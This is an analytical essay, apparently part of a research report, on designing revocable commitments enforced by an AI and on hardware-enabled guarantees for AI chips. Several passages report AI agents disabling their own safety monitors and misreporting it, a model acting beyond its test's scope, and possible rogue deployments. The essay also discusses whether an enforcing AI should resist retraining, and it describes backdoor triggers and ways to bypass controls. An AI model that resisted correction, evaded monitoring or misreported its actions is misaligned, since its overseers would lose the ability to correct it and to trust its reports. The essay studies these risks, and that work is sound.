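Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examines 114 rulings by European countries' highest courts between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, the court struck down an amendment because of an eternity clause or a similar provision that makes some amendments especially difficult. Most of these came from Central and Eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Hein judges that only about a third of the 28 rulings protected democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and that most of the others restricted democratic self-government without good reason. He concludes that such clauses are not an effective way to defend democracy.

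In *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, Hein studied 153 rulings and found that courts usually let amendments stand, and that most decisions to strike one down harmed democracy. The main explanations for this pattern were how democratic the country was, how political its judicial appointments were, and how fragmented its parties were. Eternity clauses and similar provisions gave claimants and judges the opportunity they needed to intervene.

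These findings are discouraging, but they depend on Hein's own classification of which rulings were justified. They also leave out amendments that nobody proposed because an eternity clause prohibited them, and those could be the clauses' main successes. For the nine, the most useful finding is probably the one about how judges are selected, because it suggests that how well an unamendable clause works depends on who interprets it.

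### Escapes that an enforcing AI would close

One way around an eternity clause is for judges to reinterpret it, as they did in Honduras. In 1970 Germany's constitutional court upheld an amendment that let the state tap people's phones without telling them or letting them challenge it in court. Three judges dissented, arguing that Article 79(3) forbade the amendment.

People can also replace the whole constitution. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law ceases to apply on the day that a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Albania's constitution of 1925 made the republic unamendable. Three years later, President Ahmet Zogu became king and brought in a new constitution that made the monarchy unamendable instead.

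A government with enough power may ignore an unamendable clause. When El Salvador's legislature made amendments easier, it left in place a ban on changing the rules about re-election. Olmedo describes the July 2025 vote to change those rules as a violation of that eternity clause, but nobody stopped it. The last resort is revolution, which succeeds when enough soldiers and officials stop obeying the old order.

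All these escapes need people willing to treat the old text as no longer binding. An enforcing AI that controls the weapons would not need their cooperation. If the nine adopted a new founding document, the AI would ignore it unless they had satisfied the old release rule. A revolt would also fail, because the soldiers would be machines with the same orders. People could no longer escape by agreeing among themselves, though they could still try to retrain or destroy the AI.

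Reinterpretation might still partly work. The Honduran judges found a conflict between the re-election ban and other articles of the same constitution, and a clever lawyer could probably find one in any long document. If the nine's document also promises "freedom of movement", someone will eventually argue to the AI that this includes movement to other stars. The founders can prevent this by stating which provision takes precedence in a conflict. They could also have the AI consult copies that have not changed since the first day. But both precautions also block good reinterpretations.

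The record of human-enforced eternity clauses is therefore a poor guide to life under an AI-enforced one. Germany's drafters expected that a determined majority could still get around theirs, whereas an AI would enforce the clause even if everyone alive agreed it was a mistake.

### A small unamendable core

This makes a strong case for having no unamendable provisions. The French declaration of rights of 1793 held that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. *Constitutional Handcuffs* argues that absolute entrenchment undermines the participation that gives constitutionalism its meaning. It proposes an "entrenchment simulator", which would keep the symbolic value of an eternity clause without forbidding amendment. The nine could do something similar by letting members change any provision with eight votes in each of two ballots held ten years apart.

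Long lists of permanent rules are especially risky. Suppose each rule has a 5% chance of turning out to be seriously wrong within fifty years, independently of the others. A constitution with 15 permanent rules, as in Portugal, would then have a 54% chance of being stuck with at least one serious mistake.

A permanent ban on abolishing the release rule survives the objection better than other permanent rules. Without it, members in year twenty could vote to make the settlement ban irrevocable, and members in year forty could not undo that. The ban on abolition does restrict the members in year twenty, but only by stopping them from binding their successors, which the French declaration condemns. In Mackie's terms, the nine have continuing omnipotence but not self-embracing omnipotence. Anyone who thinks that no generation should bind the next has reason to support the ban on abolition.

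*Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* similarly assesses the legitimacy of entrenchment by what is entrenched, and notes that constitutions entrench cultural traditions as well as democratic procedures and rights. The settlement ban is a policy that later generations may well disagree about, so the core should leave it out and instead guarantee that they can act on their disagreement.

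The core has a drawback when a commitment exists to assure a rival. Because it permanently guarantees an exit, it rules out the irrevocable deal that a weak party may want as protection against extortion. The two sides can reduce the danger by requiring both signatures and a long wait before any exit, but a strong enough rival could keep up its threats for the whole wait. A weak party whose survival depends on the deal could reasonably refuse to sign with the core in place.

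The unamendable core is also hard to word. Members who cannot abolish the release rule could get the same effect by raising the threshold to nine votes and leaving one of the nine seats empty. A fixed ceiling of seven votes would prevent this but be too low if the group grew to ninety. A ban on "unreasonable" obstacles would cover every case, but the AI would have to decide what is reasonable.

A more mechanical version would require that, at any time, some set of living members could obtain a release within two years if they all wanted it. The AI could check this every day from the list of members, their keys and the current rule, without judging whether a release would be wise. The check would also detect accidental problems, such as deaths that leave six members under a seven-vote rule. If the members failed to fix the problem within a year, the AI would fill empty seats from a reserve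 list drawn up by the founders, and lower the threshold only if the list ran out. It would fill seats first because a threshold that fell with each death would give a faction of five a reason to murder the other four.

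## Routes around the release rule, and repairing the enforcing AI

If five of the nine can get an engineer to retrain the enforcing AI, they could end the ban in a weekend without a supermajority, waiting period or trustee, even if every clause of the founding document is protected. People who want out of a commitment can choose between the release rule and any bypass, so making the rule stricter doesn't help once a bypass is easier.

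Designers can easily strengthen a safeguard that has little effect on the overall risk. Suppose a mistaken request has a 0.4% chance of passing the vote, as under the seven-vote rule. Over fifty years, suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone wrongly ends the ban by retraining the AI, a 3% chance by cutting its power, and a 10% chance by building a rival AI. If these risks are independent, the ban has a 17.4% chance of ending wrongly. Requiring eight votes lowers this only to 17.1% and blocks many more justified requests. Keeping seven votes but halving the risk from a rival AI lowers it to 12.8%.

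A stricter rule may even make a bypass more likely, because members with good reasons for release will start looking for one too.

### The main routes

Retraining changes how the AI behaves without changing the text of the ban. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, points out that the most obvious way to govern an advanced AI project gives its board the last word on the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The board would decide how to resolve ambiguities in the constitution and whether to amend it. By default, then, the project controls its present systems and whatever systems they build. If the nine are the board, they can bypass the release rule from the first day unless they deliberately give up that power.

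Companies already have this kind of power over their own promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may well be right, but the nine would give the same justification in year twenty.

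People can also control how the AI reads the text or what it knows when applying it. An AI that learns about launches only from members' reports could enforce the ban faithfully and still miss a colony ship reported as a telescope. It needs its own sensors, or reports from people who want the ban to hold.

Parties can get around an enforcing AI by replacing it, even if nobody alters it. In June 2016 a thief took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by software on Ethereum. The software had followed its own rules, and many users thought the result should stand. The next month, most of the network switched to an altered version of Ethereum that returned the money. A minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Similarly, if the nine hand their ships and satellites to a new AI, the old one will still hold to the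 ban but have no equipment to enforce it with. Transferring the equipment should therefore require as many votes and as long a wait as release.

Cutting the AI's power is cruder, but the power only has to stay off long enough for a launch. Either members or outsiders might do this. The Forethought note says countries left out of a leading AI project might steal the model or physically attack the project if they feared it would come to rule them.

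The hardest route to close is building a rival AI that no commitment binds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman compared a possible ban on automated armies to a ban on nuclear weapons, which needs a system that stops any attempt to break it. An enforcing AI that could stop everyone on Earth from building a rival would have something close to the power of a world government. That seems like too much power to create for a ban on settling the stars, so the nine may have to leave this route partly open and try to ensure they would notice anyone using it.

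### Whether the AI should resist retraining

Human soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and Shulman wants AI soldiers and police to refuse to join a coup. He told 80,000 Hours that refusing is "no good" if the AIs then let someone illegally reprogram them. A plotter would reprogram them first and then give the order. Shulman concludes that the AIs must also be able to prevent illegal interference with their process for refusing orders. He adds that courts may need to review violations very rapidly.

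The nine have the same problem. If the enforcing AI accepts retraining from whoever runs it, five members can escape the ban. If it resists, it protects both the ban and its own errors. Suppose a flaw in its training leads it to treat every space telescope as a settlement and shoot it down. When the nine send engineers to correct this, they look to the AI much like five members trying to escape, because both groups are trying to change its understanding of the ban after disliking the results.

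Which danger is worse depends on how likely each is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that members would misuse the power to retrain the AI during the fifty years, and a 5% chance that the AI has a serious flaw that only retraining can fix. If being stuck with the flaw causes a loss *E* and a wrongful release costs *R*, resisting has the lower expected loss when

0.05 × *E* < 0.3 × *R*,

that is, when the flaw is less than six times as bad as a wrongful release. A flaw in a machine that controls weapons could easily be worse than that, since nobody might ever regain control of it. For now, an AI that accepts correction is the safer choice, even though it makes the ban weaker.

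Shulman's argument, however, covers only illegal reprogramming. An AI could accept authorised changes and resist all others. This is better than resisting every change, but a flawed AI might not recognise a valid authorisation, and would then again resist the changes meant to fix it.

The kind of resistance the AI offers also matters, because an AI that sounds a public alarm when someone tries to retrain it does much less damage if it is mistaken than one that fights back. The nine could go further and put the resistance outside the AI, using guards, locks and signature checks to control who can reach the training system. The AI would accept changes from anyone who got through. This keeps its errors correctable, but the nine then have to trust the guards, and five members might bribe them.

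### Separating repair from release

A natural way out of the dilemma is to have separate procedures for lifting the commitment and for repairing or pausing the AI. Release should be slow and difficult because it changes what the AI is supposed to do. Repair only restores the AI's ability to do its existing job, and it may have to be fast, because a malfunctioning enforcer could hurt people every day.

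Courts make a similar distinction. Under the English slip rule, a court can correct an accidental slip in a judgment at any time, but it can't use this power because it has had second thoughts. Changing the substance normally requires an appeal. This works fairly well because a judge who did not make the mistake can usually tell a wrong date from a change of mind.

It is much harder to draw this line for an AI. Five members who want to settle the stars could report that the AI wrongly blocks safe launches and ask for a repair. They could ask engineers to reduce false alarms by making it less sensitive, until it no longer detects real ships. They could also order a repair unrelated to the ban that is bound to weaken the AI's training on the ban as a side effect. Each request might look reasonable, and some of the people making it might be sincere.

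People disagree about what counts as a fault even when nobody is plotting. Mowshowitz reports another of Calvin's criticisms, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a series of unauthorised intrusions by its models was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later withdrew from that position, and Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. An owner often has a motive to prefer one diagnosis, so the nine should not let the members who want a repair decide what is wrong with the AI.

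One safeguard is to test the AI before and after every repair. On the first day, the nine could write several hundred cases about the ban, record the right answers, and lock both away from the engineers. The repaired AI would have to give the same answers, except where the repair request had openly listed a change. If a repair secretly changed the AI's behaviour in 1% of situations, 300 randomly chosen cases would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

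But someone who wants to launch only one fleet needs to change the AI's behaviour only once. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Someone repairing the enforcing AI could plant a similar trigger for a particular day in year thirty, and 300 test cases would almost certainly miss it.

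A better safeguard is to limit what a fast repair can do. Restoring a tested copy from the first day adds nothing new to the AI, so it can't introduce a trigger, and the nine could allow it with five votes. New training could have the same effect as release, so it would need as many votes and as long a wait. Restoring the original can't fix a flaw it already had, so for those flaws the nine would have to keep the AI switched off while they went through the slow procedure.

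A separate and much simpler program, or a group of people who can physically switch the AI off, must decide whether a repair is authorised. If the AI made this decision itself, a flaw that caused it to reject valid signatures would also cause it to reject the signatures on the order to repair it.

### What stays forbidden during a pause

Suppose any three of the nine members can switch the AI off for thirty days if they think it is malfunctioning. The threshold is low because requiring more votes could be dangerous in an emergency. But if the ban lapses whenever the AI is off, three members with a finished ship can launch it during the pause, without the seven votes and 180-day wait that the release rule requires.

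The alternative is a pause that suspends the forbidden activity along with the AI. Railway air brakes work this way. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts. The nine could have launch sites fuel only ships with a permit the AI issued that day. The AI can't issue permits while it is off, so pausing it or cutting its power wouldn't help anyone launch.

While the space ban is in force, this kind of pause does very little harm, because it forbids only what the ban already forbids. After a valid release, however, members who lost the vote could call pauses to keep ships on the ground. If each pause lasts thirty days and the nine allow one a year, these members could block launches about 8% of the time, which is annoying but tolerable.

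If members can pause only once a year and use that pause on a false alarm, they have none left for a real one. Shulman has a similar worry about AI development. He told 80,000 Hours that a voluntary pause now might use up the chance to pause later, when AI is more powerful and a few extra months would matter far more. The nine members could allow a second pause in the same year if five of them agree.

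Any pause of the AI must also have a time limit. If the AI stays off for good, nobody can process a request for release, and a ban meant to be revocable becomes permanent. After ninety days, for example, a copy of the original AI could take over, or the trustee could count the votes by hand and issue permits on paper.

Suspending both the AI and the activity works less well for other commitments. If the AI has promised to send food to a poor country every month, the pause stops the food. If it is under orders to retaliate against an attack, suspending retaliation during a pause prevents a false alarm from starting a war, but it also gives the enemy a reason to attack the AI's power supply first. Permits also work only at launch sites that the nine control, and a rival with its own fuel would not need a permit.

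### Recognising a valid vote

Even an AI that nobody has tampered with must decide whether the votes it receives are genuine. A valid key doesn't show who is using it, and a person's appearance can be faked. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the company's finance chief, were AI-generated fakes. The nine could require members to vote in person, at a place where people who know them can question them.

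A member who votes in person may still be acting under a threat. Each member could have a second voting code that appears to cast a normal vote but silently calls for help, like the codes some burglar alarms accept from people who are forced to switch them off. The person making the threat couldn't tell which code the member had used. The waiting period also helps, because a member who escapes the threat can withdraw the vote. It is little use, though, if the threat is against the member's children and lasts all 180 days.

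English law offers a safeguard that relies on a private meeting. In 2001 the House of Lords said that when a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, the bank should make sure a solicitor has explained the guarantee to her, and the solicitor should see her without her husband. The meeting gives her one chance to say privately that she doesn't feel free to refuse, though it can't ensure that she is free.

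The AI might instead try to detect coercion from a member's voice and behaviour, but rejecting every vote it found suspicious would probably do more harm than good. Suppose 2% of votes come from people under threat, and the AI flags 80% of those votes and 5% of free ones. Only a quarter of the flagged votes would be coerced. If seven members voted freely for release, the AI would flag at least one of them 30% of the time. A flag should therefore lead to a private interview with someone other than the AI, not to rejection.

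Persuasion is harder to deal with than coercion, because there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind after hearing a good argument. An AI that could reject any vote it attributed to undue influence could block every release, since every voter has been influenced by something. The nine could limit it to checking for specific abuses, such as forged evidence or advisers who hid who was paying them. It should apply the same checks to votes against release. Otherwise it would reject the vote of a member who was tricked into lifting the ban but accept the vote of one who was tricked into keeping it.

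### How well AI can persuade people

Several large experiments have measured how much a short conversation with an AI can change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's agreement with a statement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

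AI also seems to be better than humans at persuading people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in experiments on subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, AI models moved opinions by 0.203 scale points on average and human persuaders by 0.135.

Weaker AI models can also persuade people well. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download, had it generate at least twelve replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9 points, which matched or beat a much larger commercial model. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. So the nine could not protect themselves just by keeping the strongest AI systems away from people who want to sway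 them.

Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, and 27% better than simply telling them to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The best model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. No member could check that many claims while talking, but a team of fact-checkers could easily do it during a 180-day wait.

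The wait should also weaken the effect. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original change. If what remained kept fading at the same rate, less than 1% of the original change would be left after 180 days. But a single follow-up isn't enough to tell whether that would happen. Some of the change may be permanent, and an adviser could keep renewing the rest.

The experiments described so far measured opinions, but a vote is an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask some of them to sign a real petition, with their real name and email address, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. The others talked to an AI about something that wasn't political. The conversations took about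 seven minutes. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second, which tried eight strategies drawn from psychology, the increase was 19.7 points.

Surprisingly, how much the AI changed people's opinions had little relation to how much it got them to act. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign. The AI seems to have mostly persuaded people who already sympathised with the cause to act on it.

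This is a problem for any test of consent that asks members what they believe. Suppose two of the nine have long thought that settlement would probably be fine but have voted no out of caution. An adviser gets them to vote for release without giving them any new reason to. If the enforcing AI then asks whether they sincerely support release, they will truthfully say that they do. It might be better for the AI to ask what has changed since they last voted no.

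These results may overstate the danger. The participants were paid to take part, and signing a petition takes almost no effort, whereas the nine would be making one of the most important decisions in history and would presumably think about it for longer than seven minutes. But the results may also understate it, because companies have since released stronger models, and an adviser who had worked with a member for ten years would have far more information about that member than any model in these experiments had about its participants. Personal information added less than one point in the 2025 experiments, but the models there had only a few facts about each person.

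### If the enforcing AI also advises the voters

The enforcing AI would be an obvious source of advice on release, because it has watched launches and rivals for decades and probably knows more about the ban than any member. But an AI that has spent years protecting a commitment may favour keeping it. As an example of this difficulty, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI asks ChatGPT, and it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI, they can't easily know whether to trust the answer.

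A small bias could matter a great deal. Suppose an adviser can move each member's chance of voting for release, which was 30% for a mistaken request and 70% for a justified one, by 10 or 20 percentage points in whichever direction it prefers. Twenty points is about the size of the larger petition effect, and ten may be more realistic for such a serious decision. Under the seven-vote rule, the results are:

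| Adviser's influence on each member | Mistaken requests that pass if the adviser favours release | Justified requests that fail if the adviser opposes release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 54% |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 77% |
| 20 points | 9.0% | 91% |

An adviser that opposes release could make the ban nearly irrevocable by choosing which true facts to mention, without lying, breaking any rule or refusing any order. The members might never notice, since each would remember making up their own mind.

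The nine should therefore separate the two roles. The enforcing AI could publish its raw observations and answer questions about procedure, such as how many days of the wait remain, but give no opinion on whether to release. Members would get advice elsewhere, preferably from at least two advisers with opposite instructions. This wastes some of what the enforcing AI has learned. The enforcing AI would also keep some influence, because it still decides what to observe.

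### How far present systems could do the job

Current AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes treat ordinary instructions as permission to remove a safeguard. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. In the first, an agent was told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system. Later, while repairing something else, it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent moving a program removed the program's safety monitor to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

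The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. According to ABC News, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

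For an enforcing AI, mistakes like these could end the ban or block its release without anyone intending it. If the nine told it not to disturb them during a holiday, it might not announce a request for release, so the people who could have objected would never hear about it. If engineers asked it to move itself to new computers and match the standard setup there, it might leave out the ban because the standard setup didn't include one, and then report that the ban was still in place.

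OpenAI didn't say how many tasks its agents completed without such problems, so the failures may be very rare. But an enforcing AI has to work for a very long time. If it makes one serious misreading every 10,000 days on average, it has an 84% chance of making at least one in fifty years.

The agents in OpenAI's cases misread their instructions, but an enforcer might also go too far in carrying them out. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally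 available models, so this rate is not a good estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

Anthropic's diagnosis is more worrying for the nine than the number is. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Enforcing a ban for fifty years is a narrow task, and an AI prone to motivated reasoning should not be interpreting the text.

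METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. An enforcing AI that could do this might keep a copy of itself running after the nine had switched it off for repair.

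In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples in the unpublished version of the report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

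That is poor support for putting a similar system in charge of a commitment. An AI that could hold off a rival state and resist its own makers would need to be far more capable than the ones METR reviewed, so its limitations would no longer keep it safe. The nine would depend on its training and their own monitoring, which are the parts METR found least convincing.

Present AI systems could still fill part of this role. An AI could watch for launches and raise an alarm, while people counted the votes and a simple program that no one could persuade controlled the fuel. The fuel would stay locked even if the AI switched off its own alarm.

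## Combining the mechanisms: jointly controlled AI chips and a worked design

A simple program that nobody can persuade could guard the chips an AI runs on, not just a ship's fuel. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a program into AI chips and letting several governments control it together. The three-part report, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, is about regulating AI rather than settling the stars, but it faces many of the nine's problems because it is a rare attempt to design a whole system in which machines enforce rules that no party can drop alone.

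### How the chips would enforce a rule

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor", and all data going in or out would pass through this processor. If someone broke into the case, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could keep records that let a company prove, without revealing anything else about its work, that it had trained no model above a certain size. It could also enforce rules directly, for example by blocking the training of a very large model that has not passed safety tests.

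The rules are part of the guarantee processor's software, and the processor accepts a new version only if at least k of the n listed parties have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this k-of-n check, which ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer once. To release everyone from a rule, the parties sign a version that leaves the rule out.

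Owners who dislike a new rule might never install it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a licence naming the oldest version it accepts. With three-month licences, owners could ignore a new rule for at most three months. An "off" signal would be less reliable because owners could block it, whereas blocking a licence would only make their own chips stop working. The nine's daily launch permits work on the same principle. The chip also needs a good clock, because if it only counted its own working cycles, owners could save up licensed time by leaving it idle.

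An update can also change who must approve later updates, since the list of signers and the number *k* are software too. This is useful when a new state joins, but it allows the two-step attack unless changing the list is at least as hard as release. Petrie and Aarne would let different updates need different numbers of signatures, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to move a setting within a fixed range. That range must not be too wide. If the smaller majority can raise the limit on training runs to a size nobody could ever reach, it can in effect abolish the limit.

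### Who signs, and what happens when they disagree

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a basic design and consider variations. In the basic design, a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign any new rules. Each set of rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on new rules before the old ones expire, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

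Requiring every approver's signature protects against abuse, because no state can impose a rule that slows down only its rival's chips. But a new restriction then needs the consent of the approver least worried about AI, and agreement takes longer with more approvers. Removing a restriction also requires every signature, so the most worried approver can block it. The chips' initial rules are therefore likely to last.

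The main alternative is a supermajority vote in which some states have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this unless each has enough votes to block new rules alone, because the others could otherwise outvote it. They say this takes *n* − *k* votes, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a rule, but it takes *n* − *k* + 1. If a rule needs six of nine votes, for example, three opposing votes can't block it but four can. Once every major state can block rules alone, the system is again close to requiring consensus. States might still accept a supermajority without individual vetoes if they don't know which of them will become dominant, because it would let the others restrain that state.

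Rules expire so that everyone has to install corrections. The first versions might last only a month, because they will probably contain bugs, and later ones might last longer. But expiry also gives every approver leverage over the others, because all the chips lock if they can't agree on new rules before the old ones expire. An approver that had secretly learned to get around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and shut down everyone else's.

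Extensions reduce this danger but create another. Suppose three approvers agree on stricter rules, and any one of them can extend the old rules. One could sign the stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, where the chips would have no way to know that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

- Require a majority for extensions. With three approvers, though, any two could refuse to extend until the third gave them what they wanted.
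- Have chips report which version they are running. A state could still claim that some of its chips went missing in transit.
- Keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and won't sign two versions for the same period. Nobody has worked out the details.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. If advanced AI could harm everyone, perhaps its development should stop when a major party withdraws consent. A stop would be easier to tolerate if it applied only to research chips, while chips that run approved models in hospitals and power stations kept working.

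The nine face less of this problem because, if they fail to agree, the space ban continues and life on Earth goes on as before, whereas an industry stops if the approvers fail to agree. The more a default hurts everybody, the more power it gives to anyone who can trigger it, so a designer should choose a default that people can tolerate for years.

### Fallback rules and ratchets

One tolerable default is what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, a strict but permanent set of rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. It might let small clusters of chips run anything, since criminals could get that much computing power anyway. It might also permit specific tasks that the authorities had previously approved, such as running a particular model with its safeguards on. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. States might more readily accept a supermajority rule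 if losing a vote only meant falling back on the baseline, though they would be unlikely to accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

The drawback is that nobody can force owners to update the fallback, so any loophole in it is permanent. Suppose the nine adopt a fallback for when too few members are left to sign anything, and it always allows telescopes, travel within the solar system and interstellar probes of up to 100 kilograms. It would also allow a 100-kilogram probe that can land and build a factory, if someone later develops one. A narrower fallback would be safer, but one that is too narrow is the same as having none.

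The approvers might also want to restrict future rules, for instance by forbidding any rule that singles out one state. States would then have less to fear from a supermajority. But the guarantee processor would have to check these restrictions mechanically, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define unfair treatment precisely enough. The nine have the same difficulty with a ban on "unreasonable" obstacles to release.

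A ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter, is easier to build. It needs little more than voluntary updates, because owners will install only the versions that give them more freedom. This stops anyone from using the system to add surveillance later, but it also stops them from fixing a security flaw or responding to a new danger. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that has just had a serious AI accident. The first rules could forbid all large computations, and the approvers could then add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe.

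If the nine put a ratchet on the space ban, later members could allow probes but could never extend the ban to telescopes. This would stop a faction from tightening the ban until nobody could escape it. It would also make every mistaken loosening permanent, so the nine should use a ratchet only if they worry more about their successors being too strict than about them being careless.

### Fixed terms that renew early

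Two parties who don't want a shared rulebook could each bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments in which users lock a set of rules into their own chips for a fixed time. Even the users can't revoke the rules before then, and the chips can prove to others that the lock is in place. To avoid a gap between terms, each side promises to renew some time before its current term ends.

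Suppose two powers each lock their chips for two years and promise to renew six months before the end. If one lets the renewal date pass, the other has six months' warning, much as it would under a treaty with a notice period. But one side has to renew first, and could be locked in for another two years if the other then declined. Making each renewal depend on the other is hard to do on the chip itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest the two sides take turns locking small batches of chips, so that neither ever risks much.

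The nine could use the same idea to replace the fifty-year ban with a series of short irrevocable ones, which would need no release rule. With two-year terms and renewal six months early, members who suddenly needed to leave would wait eighteen months on average for the ban to run out. With ten-year terms, they would wait five and a half years. But shorter terms require more renewals. If each renewal has a 1% chance of failing by mistake, the ban has a 21% chance of ending before the fifty years are up with two-year terms, compared with 4% with ten-year terms.

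This simple design is attractive when wrongly keeping the commitment in force would lose a few years at worst, but it is no use if the nine might have to leave within months.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Rivals will keep an agreement about chips only while breaking it looks worse. Aarne and Petrie test this with a model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side breaks it, both start racing, with a chance *P* of a catastrophe such as a great war or loss of control over AI. If they avoid catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins the race with probability *W*, and winning is worth *U*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement first is then worth

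*U* × (1 − *P*) × *W*,

and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Chance of catastrophe (*P*) | The agreement is stable if *W* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie think a *U* of at most 1.5 and a *P* of at least 10% are reasonable, so a side would need odds of about three to one before it gained by cheating. They expect quick detection to make such odds unlikely. They base their figure for catastrophe on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They chose a higher figure because those answers allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate. The value of winning is more of a guess, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

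If catastrophe is likely enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a side that is sure to win. This happens when *P* is greater than 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33% if *U* is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*U*, or 67%, but that seems to be a mistake, because it doesn't follow from their formula.

Moorhouse's example of two powers that could split 10,000 units is a special case of this model. On a logarithmic scale, taking everything is worth only 1.08 times as much as taking half. With no risk of catastrophe, the formula gives the same 92% limit as before. An 8% risk of catastrophe would make the split stable at any odds.

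Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model favours the agreement by assuming that defeat by a rival is no better than the destruction of both sides. If losing is instead worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the limit of 74% drops to 61%. Under the formula, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would sign the agreement in the first place if *U* is 1.5 and *P* is above 17%. A weaker rival could offer concessions to a leader who still hesitated.

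Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified behaviour than if they enforced rules. With verification alone, a side that discovers cheating can drop its own restrictions the same day, so the cheater gains little. If the chips enforce the rules, the cheater has already freed its own chips, while the victim's stay restricted until the cheater signs a new version, which it can refuse to do.

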